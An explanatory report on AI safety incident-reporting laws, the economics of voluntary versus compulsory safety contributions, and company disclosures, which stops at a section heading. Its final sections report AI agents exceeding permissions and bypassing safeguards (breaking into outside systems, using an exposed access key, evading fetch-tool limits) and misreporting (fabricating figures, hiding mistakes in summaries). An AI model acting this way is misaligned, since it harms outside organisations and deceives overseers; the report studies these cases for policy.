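# Mandatory and Voluntary Contributions to AI Safety Work and Incident Response

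## Who is asked to contribute, what, and under which rules

A contribution is any information, money or work that a company gives to AI safety or incident response. Companies that develop AI share information about failures, pay for research and oversight, and help to contain and investigate incidents. Many of these contributions are voluntary, but the European Union and California already require some of them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The United States has no federal statute requiring such contributions. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US rule that requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has done concrete harm, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create one.

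The question became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) left their developers' test environments and broke into outsiders' systems, including those of the startup Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from voluntary statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, though outside researchers have since reported more cases.

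### Information, money and work

Incident reports are the plainest example of contributed information. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers to tell the state about any critical safety incident they discover. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines four types of critical safety incident, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. On the state's reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was using the model internally at the time.

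Governments have a particular reason to want information first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the California law, describes an evidence dilemma in which regulating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the Californian approach lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the job of checking it.

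The Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) charges an assessment fee to every large frontier developer, defined as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each pays a proportionate share of the state's costs of administering the act, plus any deficit from earlier years. The fee funds only the regulator, not safety researchers or victims of incidents. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a similar arrangement, in which fees from developers fund an oversight office.

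Contributed work mostly happens inside the company. One example comes from the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that a company reporting a serious incident under the Code has to analyse the root cause, reconstruct the chain of events and set out the corrective measures it has taken or recommends.

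A single duty often combines money, work and information. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit by an outside party. The developer pays the auditor, opens its unredacted safety documents for inspection, and publishes a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The combination matters because some contributions are easier to enforce than others. A state can tell immediately whether a fee has been paid, but it will have much more trouble telling whether a company's engineers looked hard for the cause of a failure or stopped at the first plausible one.

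The kind of contribution also does not determine whether it is compulsory. Letting government experts test a model before release is a contribution of work, and in the United States it is voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements for such testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 the White House considered going further, then issued an order that only invites companies to take part.

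### Four degrees of obligation

There are at least two positions between complete freedom and a strict legal duty to contribute. Incident reporting shows the differences well, because a company's not reporting an incident means something different in each case.

Some contributions are entirely voluntary. Under California's statute, which covers frontier models, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with any other general-purpose model. Reporting is also optional for much of what frontier models do. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer suffered harm and investors have no stake in it. Outsiders can infer nothing from a company's silence in these cases.

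A pledge is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Suppose a developer pledged to publish an account of every escape from a test environment within a month. Outsiders could then hold it to that standard, and a breach would do some harm to its reputation if they found out. But the company is often the only party that knows an escape took place. Although pledges are voluntary, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive practices if its claims about its safeguards turn out to be false.

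SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both combine voluntary commitments with legal duties. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The company largely chooses what to promise about identifying and responding to incidents, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act imposes the reporting duty on signatories and non-signatories alike. According to Kodama and Chen, a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. Because the duty applies either way, Meta's refusal does not exempt it from reporting, and the Code is not evidence that voluntary reporting works.

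The next kind of duty is conditional, meaning it applies only if a stated condition is met. Nearly all compulsory incident reporting is conditional. In California, a frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovering an event that fits the definition. In practice, the company is the first to decide whether an event fits. The federal rule for listed companies makes this explicit by requiring them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors.

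Under a conditional duty, a company's silence may mean that nothing happened, that the company judged, rightly or wrongly, that an incident fell outside the definition, or that it broke the law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives the example of OpenAI, which did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the European duty may be part of the reason. A regulator can tell these possibilities apart only if it hears from someone else, which is one practical argument for protecting employees who speak up. California and Illinois wrote such protection into their laws. New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts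 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three.

An unconditional legal duty removes most of the ambiguity. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The state can therefore tell when a summary is missing without an informant. However, the duty applies only to companies large enough for the law to cover, and in California a company may choose another reasonable schedule for itself. New York will be stricter, because its oversight office must agree to any other schedule, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's summary of the act.

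These summaries are also forecasts of risk, not accounts of incidents. Neither the California nor the Illinois statute requires a company to certify at regular intervals that no reportable incident occurred, so even the strongest duty to report incidents in either state applies only if a reportable incident occurs.

### Who owes and who receives

Developers have most of the legal obligations. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws impose obligations only on them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

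Companies that deploy models, in products or in their own operations, will sometimes see a failure before the developer does. European law takes more account of these companies. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes how the AI Act treats a high-risk system as a product with a chain of responsible businesses: provider, importer, distributor and deployer. For general-purpose models, developers under the Code of Practice tell deployers and users where they can report incidents.

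In an October 2026 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that more parties share the American duty to carry out emergency shutdowns. Responsibility would be divided among developers, computing providers and deployers according to the operations each controls, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). This reasoning is sound for shutdowns, because a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot always switch off copies on other people's machines. It is less persuasive for duties to share information, because a deployer that cannot stop a model can still report what it saw.

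Outside evaluators contribute expertise by testing models or auditing companies' compliance, but they depend on developers for access and usually for payment. Lawmakers worry that this dependence could affect evaluators' judgement. Illinois forbids developers and their auditors from holding financial interests in each other, and bans any payment that depends on the result. Anthropic proposed to California that evaluators be paid from a common fund managed by the state, so that no company pays its own evaluator. California has passed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

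Incident reports go to emergency-management agencies in California and Illinois, to the financial regulator in New York, and to the AI Office that the EU created within the Commission. In the three states, the attorney general, not the agency that receives the reports, goes to court over a failure to report.

The new state laws give their weakest entitlements to the people and businesses an incident harms, who may need information and help soonest. OpenAI's agents, for example, compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure after bypassing OpenAI's internal controls. Outsiders may file reports under the state laws, but in all three states the authority must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. The incident-reporting provisions do not require a developer to notify the party its model harmed. Older laws fill part of that gap, since all 50 states require companies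 to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over violations, although an injured party keeps any claims it has under other laws.

### The main laws in December 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first of three similar state laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July. The three laws share most of their definitions and core duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as effectively a national standard because developers of the most advanced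 models will operate in those states regardless.

| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General | Signed, not yet in force |
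| EU AI Act (duties for the most capable general-purpose models) | August 2025 | European AI Office | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

For a few more weeks, California's will be the only one of the three state reporting duties in force. The Trump administration wants to displace state AI laws that it considers burdensome, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) said in August that it was not yet clear whether the federal government would challenge these three. All three laws also let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least equivalent.

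California is considering stricter rules. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown. No developer has to follow these proposals yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told him in October that they favoured wider incident reporting, including for cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority, though both could already publish every such case voluntarily.

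## The economics of voluntary and compulsory contributions

A company pays for its own safety research, but competitors can use the published results for free. Such research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who did not pay for it. Companies acting separately tend to supply too little of a public good, which is the main economic argument for compulsory contributions. Whether the argument holds depends on the contribution, and a badly designed requirement can reduce the safety work that companies already do.

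### Why every company may underpay

Suppose that five AI companies can each pay for shared safety research, and that every dollar spent returns 40 cents to each of the five. A company that spends a dollar loses 60 cents on it, although the five together get $2. A company that cares only about its own profit will therefore not pay. But if all five had to put in a dollar, each would get $2 back and end up a dollar better off.

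A promise to pay does not solve the problem. If four companies pay, the fifth gains $1.60 by not paying and only $1 by paying. Not paying is the better choice whatever the others do. A company could therefore reasonably support a law that forces all five to pay and still refuse to pay without one.

In general, let *n* be the number of companies and *a* the return to each company from a dollar that any of them spends. The problem arises when *a* < 1, so the spender loses, but *na* > 1, so the group gains. In the example, *a* is 0.4 and *na* is 2.

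This condition counts only the benefits to the companies. Suppose instead that each dollar returned 15 cents to each of the five companies and 50 cents to people outside the industry. Each dollar would then return $1.25 to society but only 75 cents to the companies combined, so even a perfectly enforced agreement among them would not fund the research. Funding it would take a legal duty or public money. Many harms from AI fit this description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate images, whose psychological and social costs fall on the victims, and concludes that companies may have too little incentive to invest in reducing such harms.

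Only some safety research is a public good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes refinements of established training methods, which companies already pursue, from exploratory work such as designing systems with provable safety guarantees. Trout, who works for an AI insurer and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, expects companies to do too little exploratory work because it has high upfront costs and rivals can copy the results. Findings that a company keeps secret mostly help that company, so the public-good argument covers only research that it publishes or could publish.

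The evidence that companies underinvest is mostly indirect. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority, but this is an opinion, not a measurement of spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) based its concern on economic theory and studies of other industries, and noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

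### When companies pay without being forced

The condition fails if a company gets back more than a dollar for each dollar it spends. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present made-up claims as fact. Customers notice hallucinations, and businesses hesitate to rely on models that produce them. A developer that fixed the problem would gain a large advantage, so no law is needed to make companies work on it.

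*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of incentive in a supply chain where one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. Each agency suffers when its own chatbot makes such a mistake, and competition generally drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The provider's safety training helps all of them, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little, which is the public-good problem again, this time for the developer.

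Tsoy's model covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes. Trout argues that the market incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because preventing a rare and uncertain event gives a company no dependable advantage over its rivals.

A dominant company may also pay for research alone, though usually for less than the group would want. If one company has most of the market, a dollar of research might return $1.10 to it and 20 cents to each of the other four. It will spend that dollar, and the others will benefit for free. But it will stop once its own return drops below a dollar, even if the next dollar would return 90 cents to it and 80 cents to the others combined.

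Reputation can also raise a company's private return on safety work, if customers can tell careful developers from careless ones. When they can't, the whole industry shares one reputation, and careless companies benefit from the caution of others. Trout notes that a public and regulatory backlash after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the profits of the entire US nuclear industry. Compulsory disclosure can therefore also strengthen companies' voluntary incentive to be careful, by letting customers compare them.

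### What happens when people can punish free-riders

Laboratory experiments have tested the public-good problem with real money. Fehr and Gächter reported such experiments in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a 1999 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2000. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Every token a student gave to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each group member, the same rate as in the example above. In one version, students could see what each of the others had given and then pay to reduce anyone else's earnings.

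| Average gift in the tenth and last round, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students punished free-riders even when they could gain nothing by doing so and would almost certainly never meet them again. Without punishment, contributions shrank over the rounds. Fehr and Gächter also cite a review of 12 earlier experiments, in which people first gave 40 to 60% of their money on average, but 73% gave nothing in the last round. Generous early contributions are therefore weak evidence that a voluntary arrangement will last.

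Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group with less money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what participants had. But each punishment took money from both the punisher and the punished, and average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. The effect ranged from a 44% loss in some settings to a 43% gain in others, and the strongest predictor was whether participants could talk to each other.

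These results support compulsion only in part. A state fine wastes less than the laboratory punishments because the money goes to the public instead of disappearing, although investigation and litigation still cost money. But the students knew exactly what everyone had given, and regulators often don't.

### When a levy replaces gifts

A levy, a compulsory payment into a fund with a set purpose, may not increase total spending on that purpose if companies already give to it voluntarily. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this effect, known as crowding out, in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

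Suppose a company gives $3 to a research fund, and the state then taxes it $1 and passes the dollar to the same fund. If the company cuts its gift to $2, it still pays $3 in total and the fund still receives $3. The company preferred this outcome when it was free to give any amount, so it will choose it again. With five such companies, the fund receives $15 both before and after the tax, but $5 of that is now compulsory.

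In the earlier five-company example, nobody gives anything, so every dollar raised by a tax is new money. A tax can crowd out voluntary contributions only if companies already make them. Companies give voluntarily when the first dollars of research are worth more to them than later ones, so that each gives up to a point and stops.

Complete crowding out also needs some strong assumptions:

- Each company cares only about the total amount of research and the money it has left, and not about whether its payment was voluntary.
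- The tax pays for exactly the research that the gifts paid for.
- Every taxed company was already giving at least as much as the tax.
- Each company takes the others' gifts as given when it chooses its own.

If the tax were $4 instead of $1, the fund would rise to $20, because the companies cannot give less than zero. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theory, that the result also fails when a change in incomes affects non-contributors or makes a contributor stop giving. A levy on companies that gave nothing would therefore add to the total, though existing donors might give slightly less in response.

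*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the prediction on 108 students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens, and the payoffs were set so that self-interested players would give three each, although the group would do best if each gave six. Some groups faced a compulsory contribution, or tax, of two tokens. In theory, the tax should not change total contributions, but the average total per student was 3.35 tokens with it and 2.78 without it. The tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens because voluntary giving fell by 71.5% of the tax. Andreoni suggests that people get some satisfaction from giving, and that the tax may have reassured them that others could not fully exploit their generosity.

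Later estimates of the effect's size differ. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete crowding out. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of the research on charities, found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in data from outside the laboratory.

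None of these studies observed AI companies. A levy that pays outside researchers would probably displace little of a developer's in-house safety work, because that work also improves the developer's own products and outside research is a poor substitute for it. The levy would be much more likely to displace companies' voluntary grants to those same researchers.

One way to limit the problem is to reward only additional effort. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give companies a 25% tax credit for safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, subject to security redactions. The publication condition matters because it lets other companies use research that might otherwise benefit only the company that did it.

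### The incentive not to look

Duties to share information can also backfire by discouraging companies from looking for flaws they would have to report. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost the company $10 million. The test saves $2 million on average, so the company runs it. If a new law then requires the company to report any flaw it finds, and each report costs it $6 million in delays, scrutiny and lost customers, the average benefit of the test falls by $1.2 million to $800,000. This is less than the test costs, so the company stops testing.

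The example assumes that a flaw the company misses will never lead to a report. If the flaw would cause a reportable accident later, the company pays the $6 million either way and the test is still worth running. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest for flaws that may never surface, or whose harm nobody would trace back to the developer. This incentive affects reports of visible accidents less than reports of alarming test results.

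Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a duty to report applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. California's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use may create the same incentive, because developers largely design the assessments they summarise.

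The usual reply is to require a minimum amount of testing as well, so that a company cannot avoid a report by skipping the test. A company could still run the test badly, so the minimum has to cover quality too, for example by specifying which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to include unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company is not punished for finding a problem that others did not look for. They favour periodic reports for many events, partly because, as METR has argued, tying assessments to a release encourages companies to rush them.

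Minimum requirements can lock in poor practice. Trout traces the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and of controlling models that may be untrustworthy, to papers from 2024. If a 2022 law had fixed a list of required tests, it would probably have included neither. Companies would have spent their compliance budgets on the listed tests, and a company with a better method might have had to run the old one too. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency narrow powers to revise what companies must report as knowledge changes. This would make the rules easier to correct, but the agency would need enough expertise to know when they are out of date.

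### The case for leaving contributions voluntary

Developers have the models, the test results and much of the technical expertise. Singer and colleagues explain that this is partly why California lets developers design their own safety practices. A regulator that writes detailed instructions for safety work has to learn most of what it needs from the companies it regulates, and the models will have changed by the time it finishes.

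No one yet knows which practices work best. If five companies try five approaches, they can compare the results and copy whichever did better. If the law imposes one approach on all five, they can't make that comparison, and any mistake in the approach affects the whole industry at once. Companies can also easily abandon a voluntary practice that turns out to be useless, whereas a legal duty tends to remain until a legislature or an agency removes it.

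Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size, because many of the expenses, such as lawyers, record-keeping and audits, do not shrink in proportion to revenue. A $2 million compliance programme costs 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules raise investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market. If the companies that leave are the small ones, the rules protect the largest developers from competition, and customers may have fewer safe products to choose from.

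Engineers may describe a failure more frankly when a regulator cannot use the description against their employer. When the law requires a report, lawyers get involved in drafting it, and a company that might have published a long technical account may instead send the state only the required minimum. OpenAI voluntarily published its summary of the Hugging Face breach when, in Arnold and Llerena's reading, state law arguably did not require any report. Outside experts, including employees of competing companies, then analysed the incident in public.

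These arguments are strongest against rules about how to do safety work and much weaker against a duty to disclose what happened, because developers' superior knowledge is why outsiders need the information. The Hugging Face case also shows a limit of voluntary disclosure, since OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny, which gives every company a reason to share less. The objection about small companies supports a size threshold, such as those in the state laws, more than it supports having no duty.

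### Criteria for choosing

The case for compulsion depends mostly on how large the benefit to outsiders is compared with the company's own gain. Companies will fix faults that annoy their customers even if no rule requires it. When an AI agent finds a way into another business's systems, warning that business may bring the developer nothing but embarrassment, however valuable the warning is, so the case for compulsion is much stronger.

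A duty also needs some way to check compliance. If nobody can tell whether companies have obeyed, only the conscientious ones will pay to comply, which makes the competitive problem worse. The thoroughness of an investigation is much harder to check than a payment, so a law may do better to require records that an outsider can inspect than to require diligence in general terms.

A legal duty should be more detailed where good practice is more settled. The law can prescribe a method if experts agree on it. If they don't, the law can still require a company to test for a particular danger and disclose the results, but let the company choose the method.

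The relevant cost includes more than the company's own expenses. Enforcement costs money, as the punishment experiments showed, and a levy may replace gifts that companies would have made anyway. Who pays also matters, because an amount that a large developer can easily afford could put a small one out of business.

The effect of mandatory reporting on candour depends on whether the information would come out anyway. Having to report worrying test results can give a company a reason to stop testing, but a duty to report visible accidents gives it little reason to change how hard it looks for problems.

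The criteria can conflict. A near miss is an event that did no reportable harm but foreseeably could have. Reports of near misses may be very valuable to other developers and take little work to write. But a regulator would struggle to notice when a company left one out, and fear of the consequences could discourage companies from looking for near misses. A duty to report them would probably produce few reports on its own, so it would have to come with minimum testing requirements and some protection for companies that report.

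## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard model weights against theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how much of this the companies had visibly done.

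### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

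The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only 17% can be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7%, so the average across all 16 cannot exceed 20.8%.

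The results on information sharing bear most directly on incident response. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, since all were members of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies also did poorly on the commitment to invite outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties, and half of them scored zero on it.

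These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it, and it may have had good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Other features of the method raised scores. Companies that don't generate audio or images got full marks on watermarking, and the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it.

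More seriously, the study could not show whether signing changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge does not account for all of their score.

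One recommendation is that future commitments should be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results. Precision alone is not enough. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20% of its computing power included a number, but outsiders had no way to check whether the company kept it.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 were easier to test on one point, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one, compared with 20 signatories. The count does not measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

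A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the rest of the pledge is hard to apply. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report about a month later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent about testing, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for such reports and gave no one the authority to settle disputes about compliance.

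The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies. One of its indicators covers reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies got an overall grade above C+. The grades combine many kinds of safety practice and rest on the panel's judgement, so they are weak evidence about incident reporting specifically. They also predate the incidents of 2026, which gave companies much more to report.

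### What companies disclosed in 2026

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, which it defines as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* states that the company wants to inform researchers, other developers, policymakers and the public. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that a case can qualify even if it did no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. These criteria are much broader than California's category for loss of control, which requires a death or injury.

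OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, so readers can calculate the delay between discovery and publication.

| Discovered in 2026 | What the model did | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | An unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its tasks | 38 |
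| 9 July | Models in training wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user | 69 |
| 25 May | A model used an exposed access key without permission, then made up the earnings figures it had failed to find | 114 |
| 25 May | A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer | 114 |

Other reports concerned agents that shared information through websites or software repositories. In one case from April 2026, agents working together on a workbook had trouble exchanging files, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

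These results are modest, but other developers can use them. Many companies let an agent summarise a long task and then continue from the summary. They now know to check whether the agent has added instructions to itself in that summary, and that models often obeyed such instructions in the cases OpenAI found.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about OpenAI from the reports. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story, says the company described the reports as an initial set that reflects neither all known cases nor the full range of severity. OpenAI also warns against using them to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. Readers therefore can't tell whether six cases are most of what OpenAI had found or a small fraction.

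Under its framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year, happened before the framework was introduced, but OpenAI has said it would have been classed as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

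A deadline also cannot start before someone notices the problem. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 a model uploaded a file in order to cite it. This appears to be the same case that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. If so, the company took about seven months to find it and nearly four more to publish it.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and broken into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had found the cases by reviewing transcripts of its tests, and it urged other developers to do the same. In a later assessment, it traced the incidents to two recurring faults: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it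 was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most worried about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

A further report followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered four kinds of behaviour:

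- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. They included a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the visa form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal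 evaluations.

Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are reasonable, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the effects were minimal.

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can cite these publications, which no federal statute required and which contain far more than the short description submitted on California's form. Some of the cases might never have become public otherwise, since a website owner who receives a strange form submission has little chance of tracing it to an AI company's test.

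Critics can point to incidents that OpenAI did not disclose on its own. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to develop criteria for such cases, and the framework followed within weeks. OpenAI also acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after others had made it public. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

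One rough test of a company's openness is whether it had already disclosed the incidents that outsiders uncovered. OpenAI did badly on this test in the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents. The sample is biased against the company, because journalists have no reason to uncover what it has already announced. In the wiki case, however, OpenAI had the information and decided not to share it, a choice that a legal duty to disclose would remove.

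### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can give up some control over disclosure by giving outsiders access. Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate its security incidents initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

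OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Letting outside evaluators read internal records improves on reports that a company writes about itself, because the evaluators may find an incident that the company missed or preferred not to mention. How much reaches the public depends on how companies use their remaining powers to redact and delay. A redaction can protect everyone by hiding a working attack method, or protect only the company by hiding how long managers knew about a problem, and readers can't tell which it does. Delay matters more for incidents than for general assessments because a warning becomes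 less useful to other developers each week.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But METR, like other outside evaluators, depends on the developer for its access, whereas the law gives bank examiners access that the bank cannot end.

### The White House Accord

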